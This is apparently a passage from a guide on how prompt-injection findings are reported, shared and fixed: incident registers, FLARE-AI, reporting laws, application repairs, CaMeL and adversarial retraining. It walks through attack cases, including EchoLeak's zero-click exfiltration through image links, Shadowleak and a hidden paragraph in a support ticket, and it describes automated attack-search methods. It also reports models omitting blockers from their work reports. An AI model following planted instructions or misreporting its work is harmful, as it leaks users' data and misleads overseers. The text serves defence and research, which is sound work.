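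## Recording a finding where other developers can see it

The tester could try the hidden paragraph on a rival's model with little more than a second account, because the script already calls the first model directly. The attack may well work there too, because developers train on much of the same internet text, use similar post-training methods and give the model its instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens. Their models can therefore end up with the same weakness independently. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, write that an attack on one system will likely succeed on another, though they don't say how often.

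Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, reports that the security company LayerX got several web browsers with built-in AI, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, to drop their safeguards. One way was to convince the model that it was playing a game. LayerX says the companies have fixed the problem. One trick worked on several browsers, but Knight doesn't say which models they ran on, and some of them may have shared one.

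A report sent to one developer usually stays with that developer. Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers who find a flaw tell nobody, or tell only one of the developers it affects. Developers don't pass reports on by default either, and Longpre and colleagues suggest that competition is the reason. The person who found the flaw therefore has to tell the other developers. Zhu and colleagues estimate that telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms, which is a lot to ask of a pentester who is no longer being paid for the work.

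### What the registers hold

Public registers could save the tester this work if developers read them and the entries contained enough detail. The field counts below come from Longpre and colleagues' comparison of 12 reporting systems.

| Register | What it holds | Main readers | Fields in its form (required) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harm from AI in use, mostly from news reports | Researchers, journalists, people who write standards | 19 (7) |
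| AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database | Failures, vulnerabilities and harms that users submit | Researchers looking for patterns | 13–19 (6) |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacks on AI systems, with techniques and defences | Security teams | 53 (15) |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards, from news coverage | Governments and policy researchers | 29 (7), in the OECD's reporting framework |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities, including ones that affect several vendors | The affected vendors, then the public | 23–29 (13) |
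| CVE list | Numbered vulnerabilities in particular products | Security teams deciding what to patch | Not compared |

MITRE, a US non-profit, also runs a scheme for companies that don't want to publish their incidents. IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) describes it as a secure way for businesses to share security incidents involving AI. Some governments, including the Dutch, use the OECD's framework, which is not a public form, to share information internally.

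CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, does the most to get a vulnerability report to several companies. Its staff contact the affected vendors and help them agree on a fix and a publication date.

The CVE list is the best known of the six, but it suits model behaviour poorly. Longpre and colleagues point out that a machine-learning model has no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state. Most models also run on the developer's servers, where users may not know when the version changes and may be unable to reproduce a fault after a repair. The paper counts only two CVE entries related to machine learning. It must be using a narrow definition, since OX Security's report on the Model Context Protocol alone listed CVE numbers for several AI tools, although those were for faults in the software around the models.

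The support assistant's leak would probably not get a number. Nobody else can install or patch the retailer's application, and a developer with a policy like OpenAI's would exclude the model's part in the leak.

### What a training team could take from an entry

Incident 1697 in the AI Incident Database concerns a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. The entry links to a report of his guilty plea. Nothing in this summary would help a training team, because the system seems to have worked as designed and the officer abused his access to it. The fix is tighter access and better auditing.

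Other entries involve chatbots, but news reports often leave out the full conversation, the exact model version and how often the behaviour recurs. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, mentions a companion chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide. A training team could usefully write its own test conversations on that subject, but it would be guessing at what the model had written and couldn't tell whether a new version had fixed the original fault.

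A technical report can be far more detailed and still be useless for training. Longpre and colleagues publish a sample report in a format that can be converted for the CVE list, AVID and CERT/CC. In the sample, a researcher recovers the final layer of weights from two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, by combining two settings in OpenAI's programming interface. One setting returned token probabilities, and the other let the caller shift them. The report covers the method, the access an attacker needs, the accuracy of the result and where to find the code.

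Engineers could reproduce the attack from that. But the fix is to restrict the two settings, because post-training would not stop the interface from returning those numbers. The sample also shows how easily a form can mislead readers. The affected-version field contains GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the description names only ada and babbage, so someone who read only the fields might start with the wrong model.

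Software that converts a prompt injection into an entry for the CVE list fills in fields for the type of vulnerability, the attack route, the privileges and user action required, and the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the support assistant, an entry could record a prompt injection over the network that needs no privileges and no click, and that exposes confidential data. A security team could judge the urgency from this, but the entry leaves out the hidden paragraph, its variants and the success rate of each, which a training team would need to write even one practice ticket.

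Public registers leave out the attack text for good reason, since attackers could use it until deployers switch to a repaired model. But this also means that other developers can't train on it.

### One form for several recipients

Longpre and colleagues built the reporting system FLARE-AI to remove the repeated form-filling. Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and compared the 12 existing systems. The forms ranged from 7 fields on OpenAI's bug bounty page to 53 on MITRE's. Only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, 9 had a route to public disclosure, and 8 coordinated with other organisations.

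Developers told the team they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and where the reporter was, since laws differ between countries. Most forms collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to an open text box. "Claude" could mean any of several model families and versions, with or without extended thinking, used through Anthropic's website or API or inside another company's product. Recipients also wanted to know whether the reporter had already gone public or was about to. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms collect this.

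People who file reports wanted something else. Security researchers warned that a long form would put them off, and academics doubted that an outsider could know whether training data or a system prompt had caused a fault. FLARE-AI's compromise is a form with six required fields and up to 30 in all, which works like this:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last one ends the normal submission, and the site directs the reporter to the proper authorities.
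2. The other two answers sort the report into one of four types, such as a vulnerability or a real-world incident, and determine which further questions appear.
3. The reporter names the affected systems, and the software suggests developers, coordinators and databases that should receive the report.
4. The reporter downloads the report in a machine-readable format and chooses who gets it. By default, the site doesn't store a copy.

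The support-assistant tester would answer no, yes and no, which makes the finding a vulnerability. CERT/CC would be the best recipient after the model's developer. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the university's experts will review reports from FLARE-AI and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with affected developers, vendors and integrators. The experts can also issue CVE numbers and public notes. The tester's report could reach rival developers this way without the tester contacting each of them.

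The retailer would have to agree first. The disclosure clause sketched earlier lets the tester report the attack only to the developer of the rented model, and only that developer may train on it. A broader clause would name CERT/CC and allow any developer CERT/CC contacts to use the report for testing and training. Lawyers may resist this, because the retailer can't know in advance who those developers will be.

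There is little evidence yet that anyone has used FLARE-AI to get a flaw repaired. The paper describes automatic delivery to dozens of organisations, but when the site opened on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues called it a demo that delivered reports to only a few. They did not give the number of reports, and no usage figures seem to have followed. The paper leaves to future research whether the system increases reporting or speeds up triage.

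Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that the system could be useful but that such schemes have to handle large numbers of reports, many of them not serious. A shared form could make this worse, since it can send one worthless report to a dozen developers. Security researchers consulted for the paper proposed software that groups reports with similar meaning. That would help triage staff, provided it keeps all the variants for the training team.

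### What the law makes companies report

Companies that don't volunteer information may have to give it to a regulator. Two duties in the EU's AI Act and two American state laws are the most relevant.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
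| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent threat | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2027 |

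Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The duty for high-risk systems was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* lists the high-risk areas, which include employment, education, essential services and law enforcement.

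A shop's support assistant doesn't fall into any of these areas. The recruiter's CV-scoring system in David C's example probably does. From December 2027, its provider might have to report a case where hidden text in a CV led the system to treat other applicants unlawfully.

The provider would then have to investigate and take corrective action. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that hurriedly switched to a newer model could break this rule. Article 73 doesn't specify retraining, so tightening a permission could count as the corrective action.

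Article 55 applies directly to the companies that train the most capable models. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 operations to train a model. These developers must track and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. According to the European Commission, most of them have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply.

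According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories to the Code promise to monitor outside sources such as research papers and incident databases, and to give downstream developers, users and third parties a clear way to report incidents. So a developer that has signed has a reason to read the registers, and the retailer should have somewhere to send its finding. However, both promises concern serious incidents, and a pentest with dummy records is far from serious enough to count.

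The retailer may also complain to the European Commission if it thinks the developer has broken its duties under the Act, as the Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* explains. But a developer doesn't break those duties just because its model follows hidden instructions.

The American thresholds are much higher. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the New York law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and that some duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. California uses the same two thresholds. A critical safety incident in New York means one of four things:

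- someone gains access to the model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model and this causes death or injury;
- the model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example through a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberattack without human oversight.

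None of the four rules would cover the support-assistant finding, because nobody was harmed. If an attacker had stolen real orders, privacy law might require the retailer to notify a regulator, but that report would be about the customers' data, not the model's training.

Other developers would learn little even from a reportable incident. A California report contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't get these documents through records requests, and that even the versions lawmakers see may omit trade secrets. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's summaries, which will contain anonymised and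 combined data, start a year later. A rival's training team couldn't rebuild an attack from these summaries, though a regulator could use them to spot a trend.

A bill in the US Congress comes closer to what the tester needs. Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer introduced it in June 2026, and Knight reports that it would have NIST develop standards for reporting AI flaws and keep a central database. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the Office of Representative Deborah Ross, describes a voluntary programme through which developers can disclose vulnerabilities in their own models, so it's unclear whether a retailer's tester could submit anything.

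### Whether registers change what developers do

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, modeling it on aviation, where investigators study each accident so that the industry doesn't repeat it. McGregor hoped that companies and governments would build their own databases and share them, but now writes that this shared system "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

According to the essay, journalists have used the database's analysis, the OECD built its reporting framework partly on the database's work, and that framework led to work on international standards. McGregor, the database's founder, also says it has helped thousands of researchers, educators and engineers build safer systems. He gives no example of a developer changing a model because of an entry, although the essay would have been a natural place for one.

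McGregor attributes companies' silence to legal liability. In a lawsuit over a faulty product, the plaintiff must prove harm, and the plaintiff's lawyers would ask for any honest internal account of what went wrong. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar suits pending. Companies still collect complaints, bug reports and flagged answers, which McGregor calls "incident analogues", but they don't describe them as incidents or harms.

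This could also explain part of the missing evidence. A developer that records "we retrained the model because of this incident" has stated in writing that the earlier model was at fault. McGregor recommends that in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That could improve models, but it would make the link between an incident and a training change even harder for outsiders to find.

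The evidence is better for ordinary software, where research cited by Longpre and colleagues shows that disclosure makes companies release patches much faster. This is probably partly because a CVE entry names a product and the affected versions, so customers can check what they run and press the vendor for a repair. The retailer cannot similarly look up which version of a rented model resists hidden instructions. Avijit Ghosh, who co-led FLARE-AI, and his colleagues told Knight that a central database would let users compare the safety of different systems and give developers a reason to fix them. That seems plausible if the entries record versions and attack success rates, but much less so if they summarise news stories.

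### Private sharing between developers

The most direct way for one developer's finding to reach another's training is closed to the public. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the six participating companies as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

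The agreement limits how recipients may use the information, but it allows them to generate synthetic data from it for fine-tuning "to address known safety gaps", to test models and to improve safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have shared security vulnerabilities and whole repositories of jailbreaks. These repositories are far closer to training material than anything in a news-based database.

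In May 2026 the Forum wrote that this sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It didn't name any model, attack or change in success rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvements came from retraining, filters or better monitoring. The claim is believable because the companies have similar problems and the agreement protects their intellectual property, but the Forum represents the companies it is praising.

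The Forum also warns lawmakers that companies will share fewer flaws if sharing one can trigger a legal duty to report it. Its members have an interest in this argument because they would bear that duty, but the argument is reasonable. A law could address the concern by keeping early warnings separate from reportable incidents. The Forum's complaint that short deadlines produce unreliable reports is weaker in Europe, where Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

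Developers outside the six don't see the privately shared material, although the Forum plans a trial with other frontier companies. Deployers and pentesters can't contribute directly. The Forum focuses on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. A leaked order for a late parcel looks trivial by comparison, even if every member's model has the same weakness.

If the support assistant's developer is a member, it could still decide that hidden instructions in a customer's ticket count as an "adversarial input", which the agreement covers. With the retailer's permission, it could pass the attack to the other five companies, and each could generate practice tickets from it. The agreement allows this but doesn't require it, and the tester would probably never find out whether they had done it.

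## Choosing between an application change, a filter and retraining

Even if the developer accepts the tester's report and reproduces the attack, somebody still has to decide what to change. A company that runs its own product on its own model can work on several parts at once. For example, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers a model tuned for the coding agent Codex, lists both safety training against prompt injection and a sandbox in the product. But for the support assistant, the retailer controls some of the repairs and the developer controls the others.

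| | Application change | Filter | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | Hours to weeks | Days to weeks, then regular tuning | Weeks to months, plus the time deployers take to switch models |
| Main cost | Engineers' time and lost features | A check on every message, and staff to deal with false alarms | Making examples, training, and retesting the whole model |
| Who can make it | Whoever runs the application | The deployer or the developer | The developer |
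| Applications protected | One | One, or all those behind a developer's filter | All those that move to the new version |
| Guarantee | Yes, for what the rule covers | Only if it is a fixed rule, and only for what the rule covers | No |
| Possible damage | Useful features | Legitimate messages | Useful behaviour and other safeguards, in every application |

(The times are rough estimates.)

The side effects of retraining spread as widely as its benefits, and the benefits may not last. OpenAI credited new training techniques with making GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes system card highlights in which OpenAI reports that jailbreak resistance regressed in the next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and that it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. The highlights don't give a cause. Whatever the cause,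 a developer has to retest a fix made by retraining with every new version, whereas a limit in the retailer's lookup code stays in place when the model changes.

### Three repairs for the support assistant

The retailer could remove the assistant's email tool this afternoon and have it draft replies for an employee to send. The hidden paragraph might still get the model to request another customer's order, but the record couldn't leave the company unless the employee sent it. The retailer would lose much of the benefit it wanted from the assistant. If 1,000 tickets arrive each day and each draft takes a minute to read, reviewing them would take nearly 17 hours a day. The employee would also get careless, as the paid testers did in Anthropic's study of approval requests.

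A milder change is to let the assistant write only to the ticket's author. That would stop the tester's original attack, which sent the record to a separate address. But the attacker is the ticket's author here, and could reword the paragraph to ask for the other customer's order in the ordinary reply. Narrowing the lookup is a better fix because the assistant could then no longer retrieve the other customer's record.

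The retailer could instead use a fixed rule to block any outgoing email that contains another customer's order number or postal address. This would catch a record copied out in full, but an attacker could ask the model to disguise the record, for instance by writing the numbers as words. The rule would also block some legitimate replies, such as one to a customer who had sent a gift to another customer's address.

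A filter that is itself a language model could cope better with disguises and gifts, but it would also make mistakes. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains a stolen record, and the filter catches 90% of those but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Staff would have to look through about 111 legitimate emails for every leak the filter stopped, and they might well turn it off within a month.

The retailer can't retrain the rented model, so it would have to ask the developer for one that ignores such text. That is hard to specify because tickets also contain many instructions the assistant should follow, such as "Please send the invoice to my work address." The model would have to learn which requests a customer may make, which depends partly on the retailer's rules.

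Suppose the developer does this well enough to cut the leak rate from 60% to 5%. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 20 tickets still has a 64% chance of getting at least one record, so the retailer would be unwise to leave the lookup open.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data. Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Office programs, and it can read the emails and files that its user can read. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study named after the attack, describe how it worked:

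1. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary business request.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's program tried to load the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

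The employee didn't have to click on anything.

Microsoft had three safeguards against this sort of attack. A classifier looked for prompt injections, but it missed this one because the email read like a request to a person. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise one way of writing them. A fixed rule let the program load images only from approved sites, but one of those sites belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch a page from anywhere, so the attacker could use it as a relay. The rule worked as written, but Microsoft shouldn't have approved that site.

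*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. It finished the repair on its own servers in May, before Aim Labs published the attack on 11 June. SecurityWeek reported that customers didn't need to do anything. The repair took about four months, even though Microsoft controlled the whole application.

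Reddy and Gujral attribute two kinds of change to Microsoft. One removes troublesome links and images from external material. The other, which they describe only as reported, gives options to stop Copilot from using external communications in some contexts. The second gets closer to the cause, but a Copilot that ignores outside email will miss things its user needs, such as a client's change to a deadline.

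Both changes lie outside the model. The public vulnerability record, as GCVE reproduces it, also classifies EchoLeak as a flaw in the surrounding software, in a category for programs that fail to clean up output before another component uses it. It would be just as fair to describe the flaw as a model following instructions in a stranger's email, but that description wouldn't have identified anything Microsoft's engineers could patch by May.

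The repair protected every Copilot customer at once, far more than the retailer could achieve by changing its own assistant. It did not directly protect other products. Copilot ran on OpenAI's models at the time, and any other company that connected those models to email still had to find and fix its own leaks.

OpenAI had a similar problem in one of its own products. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes Shadowleak, in which hidden instructions in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a user's Gmail inbox and carry what it found to an attacker's web address. OpenAI received the report in June 2025, a month after Microsoft's repair, and fixed the flaw in early August. Copying Microsoft's treatment of images wouldn't have helped, because the request came from OpenAI's servers and not from the user's program. (The two products may have used different models, so this shows a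 common weakness, not necessarily one inherited from a single model.)

Repairs of this kind can also leave the same product open to the next attack. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, discovered in February 2024, in which a phishing email made the assistant collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, but by the following January Aim Labs had a version of the attack that needed no click. Amazon's assistant Q for Business could also leak data through links, and Amazon responded by no longer displaying them as links. Willison (2025) wrote that people had already seen the same pattern in a dozen products.

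A model that reliably ignored the planted instructions would have stopped all of these attacks early. But nobody has such a model, and Microsoft couldn't have left its customers exposed while waiting for one. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever used the EchoLeak email in training.

### The case for keeping findings out of training

Many security engineers would say that sending these findings to a training team is a mistake. A security boundary should hold no matter how many times an attacker tries to cross it, but a model resists an attack only with some probability. If an attack succeeds one time in 1,000, an attacker who automates 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The measured rate also applies only to the attacks that testers tried, and a real attacker can look for others.

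Better resistance to injections could make things worse. A retailer that hears the new model blocks 99% of them may decide it is safe to let the model issue refunds or change delivery addresses. Attacks would succeed less often, but each success would do more damage. With a narrow lookup, the retailer doesn't have to guess how well the model will behave.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" supports the same advice, because removing any one of its three parts stops the leak whatever the model does. The support assistant has to read untrusted text, because customers write the tickets, but it doesn't need most of the private data. In experiments by Deep and colleagues, fixed rules worked where the model's own defences failed, which also favours checks outside the model.

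On this view, a developer that gets the support-assistant report should advise the retailer on permissions and leave the model's training unchanged. Training time is limited, and spending it on hidden text in tickets leaves less for problems that only training can fix.

### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", takes this approach a long way. It is designed so that an attacker can fool the model that reads untrusted text and still not take control of the agent. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, which proposes an extension to it, describe four parts:

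- **A privileged model** reads the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted, and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. It doesn't read the untrusted material.
- **A quarantined model** reads the untrusted material and returns pieces of information, such as an email address. It has no tools.
- **An interpreter**, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools. It labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
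- **Policies**, which are short Python functions, check those labels before each tool call and allow or deny it.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a work chat and tell him about a 3pm meeting. The privileged model writes a plan to read the chat, use the quarantined model to extract Bob's address, and send the message. An attacker who has posted in the chat can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model never receives the post.

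The attacker might still get the quarantined model to return a false address for Bob, and a correct plan would then send the message to the wrong person. Keeping the two models apart doesn't prevent this, so CaMeL also labels the address as coming from untrusted text, and a policy can refuse to send anything there.

The support assistant fits this design awkwardly because the customer's ticket is both the request and the untrusted text. The retailer would have to supply the trusted request, such as "answer this ticket". The plan could then look up the orders on the customer's account, have the quarantined model work out what the customer wants, and send a reply to the address on the account. The hidden paragraph could distort the reply, but it couldn't make the assistant look up someone else's order.

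This is a much stronger assurance than a 5% leak rate, but it depends on the retailer's policies being right, as EchoLeak showed with the approved sites. It also covers only the agent's actions, not the quality of its writing. An attacker could still get the quarantined model to supply a false summary, and the reply might then promise a refund that the retailer doesn't offer.

With CaMeL, the agent can't complete some legitimate tasks. If a customer asks the retailer to send an invoice to her accountant, her ticket contains a new address, and a policy that rejects addresses from untrusted text would reject hers along with the attacker's. An agent would also struggle with a ticket that says "please do what the courier's letter asks", because the privileged model has to plan the work without reading the letter. If one ticket in 20 had a problem like these, a retailer with 1,000 tickets a day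 would have to pass 50 of them to staff. A shop may be able to tolerate that, but the loss could be much worse for a general assistant whose users mostly want it to act on their email.

Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL checks a policy when the agent is about to use a tool, so a long plan can run up costs and then break a rule at the last step. In their example, a security team's agent analyses an alert at length, then can't isolate the affected computer because the plan didn't include a request for approval. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before anything runs. If it finds a path that would break a rule, it describes the problem to the privileged model, which tries to write a better plan. This can rescue some tasks, but the way CaMeLoT simplifies loops may make it block some safe plans too.

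*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends the design for companies that can't retrain a model, which includes nearly all deployers. It also warns that features of Python, such as variables whose type can change while a program runs, make it hard to give strong guarantees about where information flows. Each company also has to write the policies and keep them up to date as the tools change.

### What application repairs leave unprotected

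That last requirement is a serious weakness in the case against retraining. Suppose 5,000 shops build similar support assistants on the same model, and 38% of them narrow their lookups. Cobalt's clients had resolved that share of their high-risk language-model findings, and shops that never order a test would probably do worse. The table shows how many shops would leak at least one record if an attacker targeted all 5,000, assuming that attempts are independent and every shop switches to the retrained model.

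| Repair | One ticket per shop | 20 tickets per shop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 38% of shops narrow the lookup | 1,860 | 3,100 |
| Retraining cuts the leak rate to 5% | 250 | About 3,200 |
| Both | 155 | About 2,000 |

Retraining protects far better than the application repairs against an attacker who tries each shop once, but slightly worse against one who keeps trying. A shop that narrows its own lookup is safe from this leak in either case. The retailer is therefore right to fix its permissions first, but that doesn't make retraining pointless for the developer.

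The developer could also run a filter on its own servers, which would protect shops that are slow to switch models. The filter could look for hidden text in everything that reaches the model, but it couldn't reliably recognise a stolen order, because only the shop knows which orders belong to which customer.

Other findings concern the model's judgement, and permissions do little to address them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported in November 2026 that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". This kind of failure involves no attacker and doesn't require improper access. The agent only has to leave something out of its report, which no permission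 setting can prevent.

OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex. So even a company with full control of the weights fixed a fault in its model's behaviour at least partly by changing the product. This was probably sensible, since writing and testing instructions is much quicker than training and testing a new model, and OpenAI can withdraw the instructions if they cause trouble. It may also be training the next model to report obstacles without being instructed to.

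The instructions OpenAI added to Codex protect only people who use Codex. A company that builds its own coding agent on GPT-6.2 has to notice the problem, or read about it, and then write its own instructions. Those may not work as well, because OpenAI tuned its wording for Codex. Instructions also work only if the model follows them, so they don't provide the guarantee that a narrow lookup does.

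The support assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose the retailer gives it a tool for issuing refunds, the tool returns an error, and the assistant tells the customer that the money is on its way. Tighter permissions wouldn't help. A filter could compare the reply with the tool's log, and that might work well for refunds, but the retailer would need another check for replacement parcels, another for cancelled subscriptions, and one for everything else the assistant might wrongly say it had done. It would be better to have a model that reports errors truthfully.

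Security findings can also involve the model's judgement. The August 2026 attack on Claude Code used no planted instructions and succeeded because Claude made a poor decision about a stranger's files. Isolation would have limited the damage, but a coding agent has to handle strangers' files to be useful, and nobody can list in advance every file it should distrust.

A developer deciding whether to retrain could first ask whether anyone can write the limit as a rule. "Only the ticket-writer's own orders" is easy to write and enforce, so the retailer should handle that part of the support-assistant finding. "Don't act on text that the customer has no right to use as an instruction" is much harder to enforce in code and matters to every company that rents the model, so that part is worth addressing through training, even though the result will be imperfect.

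The retailer should make its repair without waiting for the developer. The developer should keep the report open even after that repair, because the tester's longer run would still give it 140 examples of its model doing the wrong thing.

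## Turning a finding into training data

The developer now has 140 records of its model requesting an order that it had no reason to look up. The developer can't train the model on these records as they stand, because that would make the model more likely to repeat the mistake. Models trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, have even misbehaved in unrelated areas. So somebody has to work out what the model should have written, and then make enough varied examples for it to learn more than how to handle one ticket about a late parcel.

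### From one ticket to a practice set

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 2.5, starting from attacks that its own tools had found. A developer could follow similar steps for the support assistant, with some additions.

The developer would start by deciding what the finding is an example of. Something like "text that asks for data or an action its author has no right to" is closer than "hidden text in a ticket", which is too narrow if visible text works just as well, or "instructions in a ticket", which is too broad because customers are supposed to write instructions in tickets. The tester's list of failed variants helps because it shows which features of the attack matter and which the developer can drop from the description.

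The developer then needs many attacks that fit the description. Google's team generated a large set of conversations involving different tools, topics and kinds of private information, and used three automated methods to search for injections that worked in them:

- **Actor-Critic** has one model propose an injection. The target model returns the probability that the attack will succeed, and another model suggests improvements.
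- **Beam Search** starts with a blunt request for the data, adds random tokens to the end, and keeps those that raise the probability of success.
- **TAP**, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, needs no probabilities. It scores each attempt by how many edits would turn the target model's output into the tool call the attacker wants.

In a fourth method, the team prompted a model to adapt the successful injections to new scenarios, which produced many thousands more. Every attack in the training set had succeeded against the target model at least once.

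The practice tickets also need a simulated environment. For the support assistant, this is a pretend shop with invented orders, a lookup tool that returns them, and an email tool that records messages without sending them.

Next, the developer has to define good behaviour, commonly in one of two ways. In supervised training, the developer writes or generates a target answer for each practice ticket and trains the model to produce it. Google generated its target answers with the model itself. The team added a warning to the end of each prompt telling the model not to reveal private information, and collected the answers in which the attack failed. A second model then removed any answer that followed the injected instructions or neglected the user's request. The team trained the model on the remaining answers, paired with the original prompts, so that it would behave well without the warning.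 Because the answers were close to what the model would have written anyway, this training was less likely to disturb its other behaviour.

In reinforcement learning, the developer needs only a way to score what the model does, not a target answer. Google also used this method. For the support assistant, the score should depend both on whether the model requested the other customer's order and on whether it answered the question about the parcel. If the score depended only on the first, a model that never looked anything up would get full marks.

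Even so, a model trained only on attacks could learn to distrust every request in a ticket. The practice set therefore needs harmless look-alikes, which resemble an attack in some way but call for ordinary help:

| Practice ticket | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Late parcel, plus hidden text asking for another customer's order | Answer about the parcel and make no other lookup |
| The same request in plain sight, posing as a note from the warehouse | The same |
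| The same request in German, inside an attached invoice | The same |
| "Please send the invoice to my work address" | Send it, if the shop's rules allow |
| Hidden text that only repeats the subject line, as in many newsletters | Answer the ticket normally |
| A question about two orders, both on the customer's account | Look up both |

Requests that merely resemble attacks are harder to write than the attacks, because the right answer often depends on the shop's rules. One shop might send invoices only to the address on the account, while another allows other addresses. The practice set should include both kinds of shop, with the rule in the system prompt, so that the model learns to check the rule rather than assume one.

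Shi and colleagues don't mention look-alikes in their account of the training set. They do report that the trained model stayed useful, scoring 1392 on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers, about level with other top models. That is good evidence against broad damage. But a model could score well there and still ignore a sensible request in an email, which is the damage this training is most likely to cause.

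Before training, the developer sets some attacks aside for testing. It's better to hold out whole categories, such as one tool, one language or one search method, than a random tenth of the tickets, since most of a random sample would be near-copies of tickets in the training set. Google trained on attacks that misused an email tool and kept a calendar tool for the test.

### The objective

Researchers usually write adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. With a second term for ordinary work, the objective is:

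$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{c\sim P}\Big[\max_{a\in S} L_{\text{attack}}(\theta;\,c,\,a)\Big] \;+\; \lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\Big[L_{\text{task}}(\theta;\,t)\Big]$$

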